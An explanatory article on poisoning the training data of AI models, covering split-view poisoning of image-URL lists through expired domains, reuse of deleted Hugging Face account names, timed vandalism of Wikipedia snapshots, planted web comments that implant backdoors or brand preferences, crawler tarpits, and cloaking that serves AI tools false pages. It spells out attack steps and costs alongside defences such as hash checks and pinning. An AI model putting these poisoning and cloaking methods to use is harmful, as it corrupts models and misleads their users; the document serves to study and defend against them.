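The other reasons for publishing lists are copyright and privacy. In a 2023 GitHub discussion, *How to deal with images that cannot be downloaded?*, a user asked DataComp to release the image files. Gabriel Ilharco, one of its researchers, answered that this would mean creating public copies of other people's pictures. With a list, later clients can't download an image from its original address once its owner has deleted it. LAION, a German non-profit that produced several of the best-known lists, states in *Questions, answered* that its datasets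 contain only links and metadata.

Maintainers have kept using this format even after serious problems with it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that LAION-5B, a list of five billion images, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found that it included child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) replaced it the following August with Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version that also consists of links and text.

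A list lets the owner of a photograph withdraw it, but it also lets whoever controls the address later put something else there.

### How the attack works

Suppose a small orchard has a website with a photograph of an apple.

1. The maintainer's program finds the photograph, confirms that it matches its caption, "a red apple on a branch", and adds the address and caption to the list.
2. The orchard closes and stops paying for its domain name. Domain names are leased, so this one eventually returns to the market. The published list doesn't change.
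3. An attacker reads the list, notices that the domain has lapsed and buys it. The attacker then sets up a server that returns a picture of a particular dog at the apple's old address.
4. A client runs a download tool on the list. The tool requests the address, receives the dog and saves it with the caption "a red apple on a branch".

The attacker cannot change the caption or add rows to the list. But the attacker doesn't need to guess when anyone will download the images, because the server returns the dog picture to every client for as long as the attacker keeps the domain. Clients who downloaded the images before the attacker bought the domain are safe as long as they keep using their old copy.

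An attacker could also break into a working website, pressure its owner or alter unencrypted traffic in transit. Carlini and colleagues focused on expired domains because buying one takes little skill. Criminals already buy expired domains for other purposes, such as taking over email addresses or distributing malware through code that other sites still load.

The maintainer's quality checks don't protect the client from swapped images, because the maintainer ran them on the originals. Many maintainers filter their lists with CLIP, a type of model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are similar when an image and a text match. DataComp publishes CLIP's similarity score for each image-text pair, and its filtering scripts use the published scores. A swapped image therefore passes or fails based on the score of the image it replaced, unless the client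 recalculates the score after downloading.

### How many images were for sale

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two distant data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it in the Domain Name System, the directory that computers use to find websites. An expired domain counted as buyable if at least one registrar (a company that sells domain names) was offering it in August 2022. They excluded names that speculators already held, since buying from a speculator is slow and often expensive.

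They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated what share of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000. The table gives their results, including three datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper. The last column is that share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000, at least | Number of images, roughly |
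|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
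| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 250,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 450,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 35,000 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | 55,000 |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | 38,000 |

Older lists tend to have a larger share of images on expired domains, because the domains have had more time to lapse. Carlini and colleagues conclude that older datasets are easier to poison, which is true if an attack needs a fixed share of the data. If it needs a fixed number of samples, the large recent lists were cheaper to poison. The same $1,000 bought control of about 190 images in PubFig and about 750,000 in COYO-700M.

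Less money would have been enough. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000 images) for no more than $60 a year.

Carlini and colleagues also used COYO-700M to test whether downloading a list as soon as it came out would keep a client safe. The maintainers released the dataset on 30 August 2022, while the researchers were writing their paper. That day, the researchers found that 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that somebody could buy for less than $1,000 in total. The maintainers had collected the data over nearly a year, and some of the domains they visited early on had expired before they finished.

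Most of the images an attacker could replace by buying a lapsed domain were on small sites. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found that the 50 largest domains supplied about 45% of the images in two English-language subsets of CommonPool. These domains belong to companies such as Pinterest, which are unlikely to forget to renew them. The remaining images are spread across many small sites. LAION-400M drew on 5.6 million domains, averaging about 73 images each. Someone downloading a dataset could avoid most lapsed domains by keeping only images from the largest hosts, but would lose more than half the data.

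### Whether anybody still downloaded the lists

Buying expired domains works as an attack only if some clients are still downloading the images. To find out whether they were, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of the ten datasets, three that had hosted the most images and three chosen at random. They logged every request to these domains for a year from August 2022. Their server answered each image request with an error message, so no one received poisoned data.

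The server received about 15 million requests a month, some of them from web crawlers and other visitors who were not downloading the datasets. The researchers counted an IP address as a dataset download only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on their six domains, including some from each domain, and if at least half of its requests were for listed images. For Conceptual Captions 3M, these rules reduced 2,401 IP addresses a month to 64. Most of the downloaders they identified requested the images in list order, some in a few hours and others over several weeks. Since the lists are in random order, visitors who followed that order were probably downloading the dataset.

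The six-month count came to more than 800 downloads that could have been poisoned. The true number was probably higher, because the counting rules missed clients that spread a download over several internet addresses and people who used only part of a list. The billion-image lists had surprisingly few complete downloads, mainly because people used them as a source for smaller datasets such as LAION-Aesthetics.

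### The search for real attacks

Split-view poisoning had been possible for years, so the researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already used it. They searched for domains that had changed owner since the dataset's release and now served different images.

The researchers had the original files for Conceptual Captions 3M. Among domains hosting more than ten images, they found one that fitted the pattern. It belonged to a domain speculator whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. Comparing the files exactly turned up two more domains, but in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse and then renewed it, and the images had only been saved again in a different form.

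For LAION-400M, the original files no longer existed, so the researchers compared CLIP embeddings instead. By August 2022, nine months after the release date they used, 183 million images had changed, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

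The result for Conceptual Captions is fairly strong, although an attacker who spread the poison over many tiny domains would have escaped the search. The result for LAION-400M is weaker because the researchers inspected only about one in a thousand of the domains with changed images. They might also have missed poison that a careful attacker served only to visitors that looked like dataset download tools.

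### What 1,000 replaced images did to a model

Earlier poisoning experiments on models like CLIP had used about three million images and let the attacker write the captions. An attacker who buys domains has to use the captions already in the list, which might have made the attack much harder. To test this, Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP model on LAION-400M after replacing some of the images in their own copy.

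In one experiment, researchers tried to make a model mistake a particular picture for something else, such as an apple. They found 1,000 captions containing the word "apple" whose images were on domains that could be bought, and replaced all 1,000 images with the chosen picture. The model then learned similar representations for the picture and the word. They did the same for ten labels, using domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total. The attack worked for 60% of the targets.

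In a second test, the researchers tried to make harmless pictures trigger the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The filter compares a picture's CLIP embedding with those of a list of sexual concepts and blocks the picture if any are too close. The researchers chose captions that LAION's metadata marked as unsafe and again replaced 1,000 images for each of ten harmless pictures. They report a success rate above 90% in the main text and 90% in the appendix.

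Each attack altered only 0.00025% of the dataset. Training such a model is expensive, so the researchers planted all 20 attacks in a single training run. The success rates therefore come from one model, with ten targets per test, and another run might give noticeably different figures. The attack repeated one picture 1,000 times, so a client who removed duplicate images after downloading would probably have stopped it, although an attacker could make each copy slightly different.

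For $60, an attacker could control about 40 times as many images in LAION-400M as one of these attacks needed. Finding enough captions that mention the right label is harder, so the researchers picked labels that appeared at least 1,000 times on cheap domains.

### Checking each image against a hash

A client can stop split-view poisoning by checking each downloaded file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes.

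1. When building the list, the maintainer computes the hash h = H(x) of each image file x exactly as the website sent it, and publishes h next to the address and caption. H is a standard function such as SHA-256.
2. The client downloads a file x′ from the address and computes H(x′) before resizing or converting the image.
3. The client keeps the file if H(x′) = h and discards it otherwise.

In the orchard example, the picture of the dog has a different hash from the photograph of the apple, so the client throws it away. The attacker would need a picture of the dog with the same SHA-256 hash as the photograph, and nobody knows a practical way to make one.

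The check shows only that the client received the same file as the maintainer. If the attacker already owned the domain when the maintainer downloaded the file, the published hash matches the poisoned file. Adding hashes to an old list from a fresh download has the same problem, because they match whatever is at those addresses now. Carlini and colleagues therefore published hashes only for datasets where they had the original data or something close to it. The check also depends on the integrity of the list, since anyone who can edit the list can change its hashes.

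The check takes little computation but discards a lot of harmless data. Websites routinely compress, crop or resize their pictures, and any of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M with one from 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. The check would therefore discard 1.8 million usable images, or 62% of those available.

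Downloading a newer list doesn't avoid this problem. After nine months, 183 million of the images in LAION-400M had changed, about 45% of the list. The comparison of embeddings didn't count very slight changes, so a hash check would probably have rejected more.

How much accuracy a model loses when images are missing depends on the size of the list. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced CommonPool, reports results for CLIP models trained on random parts of the data. With a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, keeping only a quarter lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, from 45.9% to 44.7%. With a pool of 12.8 million and ten times the usual amount of training, keeping a quarter lowered it from 10.2% to 2.3%. A client with a billion images can probably lose more than half of them without much loss of accuracy, but a client with a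 few million may not be able to.

These figures are only a rough guide, because the images that pass a hash check are not a random sample. They come from sites that don't modify their files, so the check may remove nearly every image from a large host that has recompressed its pictures.

### Why perceptual hashes don't solve the problem

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint meant to stay the same when an image changes only slightly. A client that compared perceptual hashes would keep most of the 1.8 million images, because compressing a photograph barely changes how it looks. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes.

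But a perceptual hash has to give the same value for many different files, and an attacker can exploit this by making small changes to the dog picture's pixels until its perceptual hash matches the apple's. The changes can be too faint for a person to notice, so the picture still works as poison and now passes the check. Carlini and colleagues cite several studies that defeated perceptual hashes this way. They conclude that such a check would not meaningfully prevent their attack, though it would catch advertisements, error pages and other accidental replacements.

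As a compromise based on the method used to search for real attacks, a client could keep every image that matches its cryptographic hash and look up the domain's registration date for the rest. If the domain has had the same owner since before the maintainer's visit, the change is probably harmless. If somebody registered the domain afterwards, the client should discard the image. This would save many recompressed images, but the client would have to look up millions of domains, and it would not protect against an attacker who breaks into a site that still has its original owner.

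### What datasets and tools check by default

When Carlini and colleagues submitted their paper to a security conference, the reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no new weakness. The researchers replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked these checks. Both points are fair, and the practical risk now depends on how often clients use the checks.

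More maintainers now publish hashes. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six lists, the two Conceptual Captions datasets and four from LAION, added SHA-256 hashes of the images. Gadre and colleagues included hashes in CommonPool from the start, explicitly to protect against poisoning. But the three datasets from 2023 at the bottom of the table above had none when Carlini and colleagues examined them. Two large collections from 2024, *MINT-1T* (2024) and *OmniCorpus* (2024), also rely on image addresses. Both come with a questionnaire that covers whether the linked content will stay constant, and the only risk mentioned in either answer is that the content may become unavailable.

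Publishing hashes gives little protection if the download software does not check them. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes years earlier, and Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset. Only one script per dataset could check the hashes, and only the FaceScrub script did so automatically.

The main tool for larger lists is Beaumont's *img2dataset* (2021), which accounted for about three quarters of the requests in the monitoring study. Carlini and colleagues added an optional hash check to it, controlled by the setting verify_hash. The default is still "None", according to the documentation for version 1.47.0, current in October 2026. The tool does compute a SHA-256 hash of each file by default, but only to record what it downloaded. A client who sees hashes in the output could easily assume that the tool has compared them with the list.

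The client turns on the check by setting verify_hash to the name of the column that holds the published hashes and the type of hash. The example in the documentation uses MD5, an older function for which attackers can create two different files with the same hash. SHA-256 is the better choice if the list includes SHA-256 hashes.

DataComp's official script for CommonPool runs img2dataset, and its instructions don't mention a hash check. The version of the command that a user posted in the 2023 GitHub discussion leaves verify_hash unset. A client who follows the instructions therefore downloads a list that contains SHA-256 hashes but doesn't use them to check the images.

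Researchers still sometimes check only that an image is available. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) drew 10,000 image-text pairs from Re-LAION and confirmed that each address was properly formed and that a server responded, but an attacker's server would pass both checks.

The defaults are partly deliberate. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION made the hashes for LAION-400M optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Beaumont argued in the GitHub discussion that the web changes constantly and the law restricts copying, so developers should adapt their training methods to changing data instead of trying to freeze it. In Beaumont's view, a collection that never changes would require a service that hosts only images permanently in the public domain. That position is reasonable for somebody comparing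 models trained on slightly different downloads, but it doesn't help a client who needs to know whether somebody changed the images on purpose.

No newer count of expired domains seems to have been published, so the percentages in the table are not a reliable estimate of today's risk. More domains have surely lapsed since 2022, but speculators or others may have bought some of the best ones. Download failures are a poor substitute for a count. Users in the GitHub discussion retrieved between 86% and 95% of CommonPool's images in 2023, and one of them traced only about 2% to invalid links. Many of the other failures came from network problems or blocked requests.

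A client who can get a stored copy of the images from a trusted source avoids any changes made to the pages after the curator saved them, though the copy may still include earlier tampering. A client who has to use a list should download the images once, check their hashes and keep the files.

### Deleted account names on model and dataset hubs

Someone else may also be able to take over the address of the list itself. Many maintainers publish on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, where each item's name begins with the name of the account that owns it. Re-LAION's English list, for example, is called laion/relaion2B-en-research-safe. Software often fetches an item by this name alone.

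*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again. The new owner can then upload a different model under the old name, and programs that still refer to that name will download the replacement.

If the organisation deletes its account, those programs stop working for a while, which may alert their users. The danger is harder to notice if the organisation first transfers its models to another account, as might happen after a takeover. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name and recreates the model, the redirection stops and users receive the attacker's version without any interruption.

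Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on two commercial services that offer models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On each, they found models whose owners had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the deleted account names, uploaded a model containing hidden code and gained access to the machine that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models with reusable names. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and blocking their deployment, but in September 2025 the researchers wrote that the risk remained.

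The tests covered only models, but the same takeover probably works on Hugging Face datasets, since they also carry account names. If it does, it would give an attacker more power than buying an expired domain. The attacker could rewrite the captions, add rows and publish new hashes that match the poisoned images, so the client's hash check would succeed.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, or requesting a specific saved version of an item by its identifier as well as its name. On Hugging Face, that identifier is computed from the content, so an attacker who recreates the account cannot reuse the identifier for different files, and the download should fail. They also suggest keeping a checked copy in storage that the client controls, and searching code, including default settings and example notebooks, for references to accounts that no longer exist. Pinning a list of addresses keeps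 only the list from changing, so the client still has to check the hash of every image it downloads.

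## Collecting web pages that outsiders can edit

If a curator saves web pages and publishes the saved copy, nobody can change the content later by buying a domain. An attacker has to change a page before the curator's program saves it, and the change has to stay up until then. That is easy on a site the attacker owns. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so an attacker usually has to edit an article just before the program saves it.

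### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy its live site, so developers train on the snapshots of the whole encyclopedia that it publishes, called dumps. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018, and 1.5% of the Pile, a large open collection of text. A published snapshot doesn't change, so any vandalism it captures stays in it, even if an editor corrects the live article ten minutes later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for an attack that exploits this.

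They found the copying schedule easy to predict. In 2022 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, and each went through its own block of articles in order of ID number. The job took nearly a day, so an attacker who knew only the starting time could still miss a particular article by many hours. But Wikimedia published the starting time of each snapshot, and the programs moved at almost the same pace every time. The attacker could therefore estimate

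tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ′ − t₀′)

where tᵢ is the time at which a program copies article i, t₀ is the start of the snapshot, and the primes mark the previous snapshot. If the last snapshot reached an article 9 hours and 40 minutes after starting, the next one should take about as long.

Wikimedia didn't publish tᵢ′, but anyone can estimate it from the public edit history. If the last snapshot includes Monday's edit to an article but not Thursday's, the program copied the article at some point in the three days between them. Neighbouring articles in the same queue narrow this interval. If an earlier article includes an edit from 09:20 on Tuesday and a later one lacks an edit from 10:00 that day, the program copied the article between 09:20 and 10:00. Carlini and colleagues fitted a straight line through such intervals. On average, the line was no more than 27 minutes away from the true time, and most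 of their predictions for the next snapshot were right to within about half an hour.

The researchers studied 18 months of past edits to estimate how long a malicious edit would last. They identified reversions by phrases that editors commonly use in their comments, and assumed that each reversion undid the edit just before it. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

A timed edit can fail because it comes too late, after the program has copied the article, or because it comes so early that an editor undoes it first. Carlini and colleagues combined the two risks as

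A(a) = (1 / N) · Σ kᵢ · (1 − Rᵢ)

Here N is the number of articles, and the attacker edits each one at its predicted copying time plus an adjustment a. The term kᵢ is 1 if the edit comes before the earliest time the program could have copied the article, and 0 otherwise. Rᵢ is the chance that somebody has undone the edit by the latest possible copying time. The best choice of a gave a result of 6.5%.

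Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia, but the figure is easier to interpret as the chance that a single timed edit to a randomly chosen article enters the snapshot. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would therefore have to make about 3,800 edits in a day, which Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would make difficult. However, the formula counts an edit as late whenever it might have been late, and it allows only one attempt per article. An attacker targeting a few rarely edited articles could probably achieve a much higher success rate.

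Smaller Wikipedia editions were often easier targets. Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found success rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The rate was higher than in English for 22 of the 35. A small edition takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, which makes the copying times more predictable. The lowest figures may be misleading, because editions with few edits have wide intervals, for which the formula gives a very low minimum. Developers who work in these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia. For example, the multilingual version of BERT was trained only on Wikipedia.

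### Two remedies, and what Wikimedia has changed

The first remedy is to copy the articles in random order, so that the attacker can't predict when a program will reach an article. The edit then has to remain in place for as long as the snapshot takes. Half of reversions come within five minutes, but some vandalism lasts so long that the average is 2.5 hours. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if Wikimedia spread the copying evenly over 24 hours, about 89.5% of articles (1 − 2.5/24) would be safe from a given attempt.

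The remaining 10.5% is not comparable with the 6.5% that the attack achieves without any defence, because 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate and 10.5% comes from an average. A fairer baseline is the 32% of reversions that take over an hour, because an attacker could time an edit to within roughly an hour. Against that baseline, random order would cut the attacker's success by about two thirds. It would help less against an attacker who used many accounts to restore the edit each time an editor removed it.

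The second remedy is to delay the release. Wikimedia would copy each article, hold the copy for a day, apply any reversions that trusted moderators made in the meantime, and then publish. Extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Only reversions by trusted moderators would be applied, because otherwise an attacker could use the same process to remove good text. Neither remedy helps with an edit that looks right to human readers, and both are weaker for articles that few people watch.

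Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, and researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged it. The foundation has since rebuilt much of its snapshot system, apparently for other reasons. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a public task record, staff decided in January 2026 to publish a new set of exports alongside the old ones and to reduce both to one a month. According to the foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, the purpose was to guarantee a level of service and switch off the old export. Neither record gives security as a reason or describes random ordering or a delay for reversions.

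The new exports collect revisions from a stream of edit events, usually about an hour behind the live site, instead of using programs that work through a queue of articles. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions*, the system compares the result with a copy of the main database every day and every month to find revisions it has missed. This removes the predictable queue, but the attack may still work. If an export takes the latest revision of every article at one fixed moment, an attacker who learns that moment can time all the edits to it.

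The old system still produces pages-articles, a combined file of current article text. The foundation's download page, *Wikimedia Downloads*, recommends the new exports, but in the task record one volunteer listed several tools that depend on pages-articles. A client who trains on that file should assume the 2022 attack still works.

A client can apply the delay without Wikimedia's help. The new exports include complete revision histories, so the client can take each article's newest revision that is at least a day old and was not reverted within a day. This requires a much larger download, and the articles will be slightly out of date. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, also offers a feed of every change as it happens. A client using the feed receives the vandalism first and the reversion later, and needs to process both before finalizing the training set. Since April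 2023, Wikimedia Enterprise has included "credibility signals" in its data, which may help a client decide which edits to hold back.

### Planting comments on ordinary websites

Wikipedia is a small part of most language models' training data. It accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training collection from the Allen Institute for AI. About 97% of the documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of pages from across the web. Carlini and colleagues had no good remedy for poisoning in such an archive, because it has no moderators and no trusted earlier version to compare with.

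Victoria Graf and colleagues looked at what an outsider could do to this larger part in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Their attacker runs a program that posts comments under articles and blog posts, and neither knows nor controls which pages will end up in a training set. To estimate how many comments would get there, they developed a method called HALFLIFE. It calculates the inclusion probability, the chance that text aimed at a web page ends up in the final data, as a product:

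P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that a page accepts comments. P(captured) is the chance that the comment remains after a program converts the page to plain text, and P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the filters developers use to select training data. For comments, their product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

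The table shows what happens to 100,000 crawled pages at each stage. The percentages are from Graf and colleagues, who used the filters published with Dolma 3. The last column comes from multiplying these percentages.

| Stage | What the page or comment must pass | Share that passes | Pages left of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment section | The page shows signs of a comment system | 3.4% | 3,400 |
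| Text extraction | The extraction program keeps the comment when it strips menus and other clutter | 71.9% | 2,440 |
| Rule-based filters | Blocklists of addresses, and limits on page length, word length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 700 |
| English filters | A classifier gives at least a 65% probability of English, and the text has two or more very common English words | 40.4% | 280 |
| Quality filter | A second classifier scores the page above a threshold set for its topic | 47.1% | 134 |

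Removing duplicate documents made no difference to survival.

The filters remove most pages, but a planted comment has little effect on whether a page is removed, because the filters assess each page as a whole. A 40-word comment under a long article passes or fails mainly because of the article. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve significantly. One comment that passed stated that gravity does not exist in Australia.

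A gibberish backdoor needed only 250 poisoned documents. To get that many into the final data at an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try to poison roughly 190,000 pages (250/0.0013). The paper's introduction gives the probability as 0.15%, which would lower the number of pages to about 167,000.

The attacker has to look at 190,000 pages, but 96.6% of them have no comment section, and a program can skip those. On pages that accept comments, the survival rate is about 4% (0.719 × 0.055), so the attacker has to post only about 6,300 comments, far fewer than spammers post.

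Other factors push the number back up. The 3.4% includes pages that require a login to comment. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comment systems let people post without an account, so an attacker without accounts would need to look at more than four times as many pages. The crawler also has to visit the page after the comment is posted and before a moderator deletes it.

The comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words, or around 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as much as the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments, and would therefore have to post more than 200,000. Longer comments would reduce that number, but moderators are likely to notice several hundred words of gibberish.

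Graf and colleagues replaced comments in stored copies of pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 collection, and didn't post anything on real websites. To check that posting works, they set up private copies of WordPress, the most common platform, with default settings. All three of their automated methods succeeded without an account. Their figures therefore don't account for spam filters and moderators on real sites. They also tested only one open set of data filters, and large AI companies may crawl and filter differently.

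### Why advertisements don't work

Text advertisements seem to be absent from Common Crawl, although they look like an easier way to place text on other people's pages. Anyone can buy one, and the site owner seldom approves each one. Graf and colleagues found none in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 Common Crawl pages, and almost 93% of the slots were empty. When somebody opens a page, a script in their browser holds an auction for the slot and loads the winning advertisement. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it, without running scripts, so it saves the slot without the advertisement.

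Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers collected 10,000 of the pages again with an automated browser. This time most slots filled, but about 76% of them contained a frame from another site. Browsers isolate such frames from the surrounding page, and the text extraction doesn't capture their contents. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, but on inspection all of it was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray program code, and none came from an advertiser.

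The probability of capturing an automatically placed advertisement when collecting a page is practically zero, so it doesn't matter how many advertising slots an attacker buys. This finding applies only to automatically placed advertisements. An article that a company pays a website to publish is part of the page like any other text, but someone at the website would usually have to agree to publish it.

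### What the comments did to trained models

Graf and colleagues tested whether comments that get through have any effect by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3. They added short exchanges in favour of one of two rivals, such as Citroen over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. These exchanges made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. They checked whether a model gave a higher probability to sentences favouring the promoted company than to the same sentences with the names swapped. Models trained without the exchanges did so about 51 to 57% of the time.

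They then fine-tuned each model on unpoisoned example requests and good answers, a step called instruction tuning. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the score before and after this step.

| Parameters | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1% poison, after | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
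| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

Before tuning, the larger models were at least as easy to influence as the smaller ones, and much easier to influence at the lowest poison rate. After tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect of the 0.1% poison, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Each score is based on 20 held-out sentence pairs for each of three rivalries, so a remaining effect of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

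Those results came from poison written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily find. The researchers also tried a plain question and answer without labels, which looks much more like a real comment. This version worked nearly as well before tuning, adding 18.2 points in the largest model, but the effect was gone after tuning (−0.3 points).

Zhang and colleagues had found that planted preferences survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so it is too early to conclude that instruction tuning solves the problem. The two studies used different tuning data and different amounts of pretraining. But the comment experiments suggest that poisoning through comments is unpromising for an attacker, partly because even the lowest poison rate, 0.001% of tokens, is hard to reach. If an average document has 1,000 tokens and a comment has 50, that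 rate requires one poisoned comment in every 5,000 documents. In a collection of a billion documents, 200,000 comments would have to survive, so the attacker would have to post about five million.

A backdoor would need far fewer poisoned pages. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which may help against backdoors. Graf and colleagues tested this with four kinds of poison. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but random characters survived in only 1.2%. For a jailbreak, the harmful answer usually survived, but the trigger survived in only 6.7% of documents. Rewriting therefore defends fairly well against strange strings but poorly against ordinary false statements. The test didn't include triggers made of ordinary words. Rewriting also takes a lot of compute, because a model has to process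 every page.

A client could also remove comments during text extraction, or filter them separately from the article. This deals with the attack most directly, but it also loses genuine discussion, some of which is useful training text. As milder measures, Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post and comparing successive crawls of the same page to find text that visitors have added. They expect the risk to be greater in languages with less text on the web, where the same number of comments makes up a larger share.

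### Baiting crawlers on purpose

Some site owners want crawlers to collect bad data. A campaign called Poison Fountain started in January 2026 with the declared aim of damaging AI systems, which its organisers consider a threat to humanity. According to Futurism, relaying a report in The Register, participating site owners hide links in their web pages where human visitors won't notice them, and crawlers that follow the links receive a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. A member told The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

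Other tools mainly try to waste a crawler's time. Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, programs that generate pages of meaningless text for as long as the crawler keeps following links. Nepenthes originally used a Markov generator, which picks each word according to which words tend to follow the previous ones in some sample text. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, offers a similar tool. The security writer Bruce Schneier writes in *AI Data Poisoning* that it leads unauthorised crawlers into a maze of realistic but irrelevant AI-generated pages, on the theory that blocking them would only alert their operators.

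Before November 2026, nobody had measured the output of the text and code tools among these. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines whether crawlers capture the output of Poison Fountain, Iocaine and Nepenthes, and whether data curation removes it. StarCoder2, an open family of code models, learned from files in public code repositories, so bugs that Poison Fountain placed on a web page would not have reached that part of its training. To test Poison Fountain's code against StarCoder2's filters, the researchers had to assume that someone had uploaded it to such repositories.

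No public evidence links a fault in a released model to any of these tools, and there are reasons to expect their effect to be small. Buggy code without a trigger is indiscriminate poisoning, in which clean data counteract the damage, so the campaign would need to supply a noticeable share of all the code in a model's training data. Filters are also more likely to catch a tarpit page than a planted comment, because the page has no genuine article around it. A crawler can reduce the effect further by limiting how many pages it takes from any one site. None of this would protect against somebody who used the same hidden links to deliver a few hundred documents that plant a backdoor.

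### Pages that show crawlers different content

Hidden links are a crude way to keep poison away from human readers. A server can also send different content from the same address, depending on who requests it. A program requesting a page normally sends a line of text, called the user agent, that identifies it. OpenAI lists GPTBot as one of the names its crawlers use. A server needs only one rule to send the false page to GPTBot and the real page to everyone else. Search engines have fought this trick, known as cloaking, for decades.

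In *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), the security company SPLX demonstrated cloaking, in which a website shows AI tools different content from what people see. SPLX built a website for an invented designer that looked ordinary to people but described her to AI tools as a saboteur with a record of failed projects, and the tools repeated the description. In a second test, five invented candidates applied for a job, and one of them served AI tools an inflated CV. OpenAI's Atlas browser scored her at 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. The same model scored her at 26 and ranked her last when it was given the CVs that people would see. SPLX sells security products for AI, so it has an interest in the result, but the method is simple enough for anyone to repeat.

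These tests used tools that read the pages while answering a question, and nobody trained a model on the false versions. The same rule would work on a crawler that collects training data if the server recognises the crawler. The hash checks that protect lists of web addresses do not help here, because the curator itself saves the false page.

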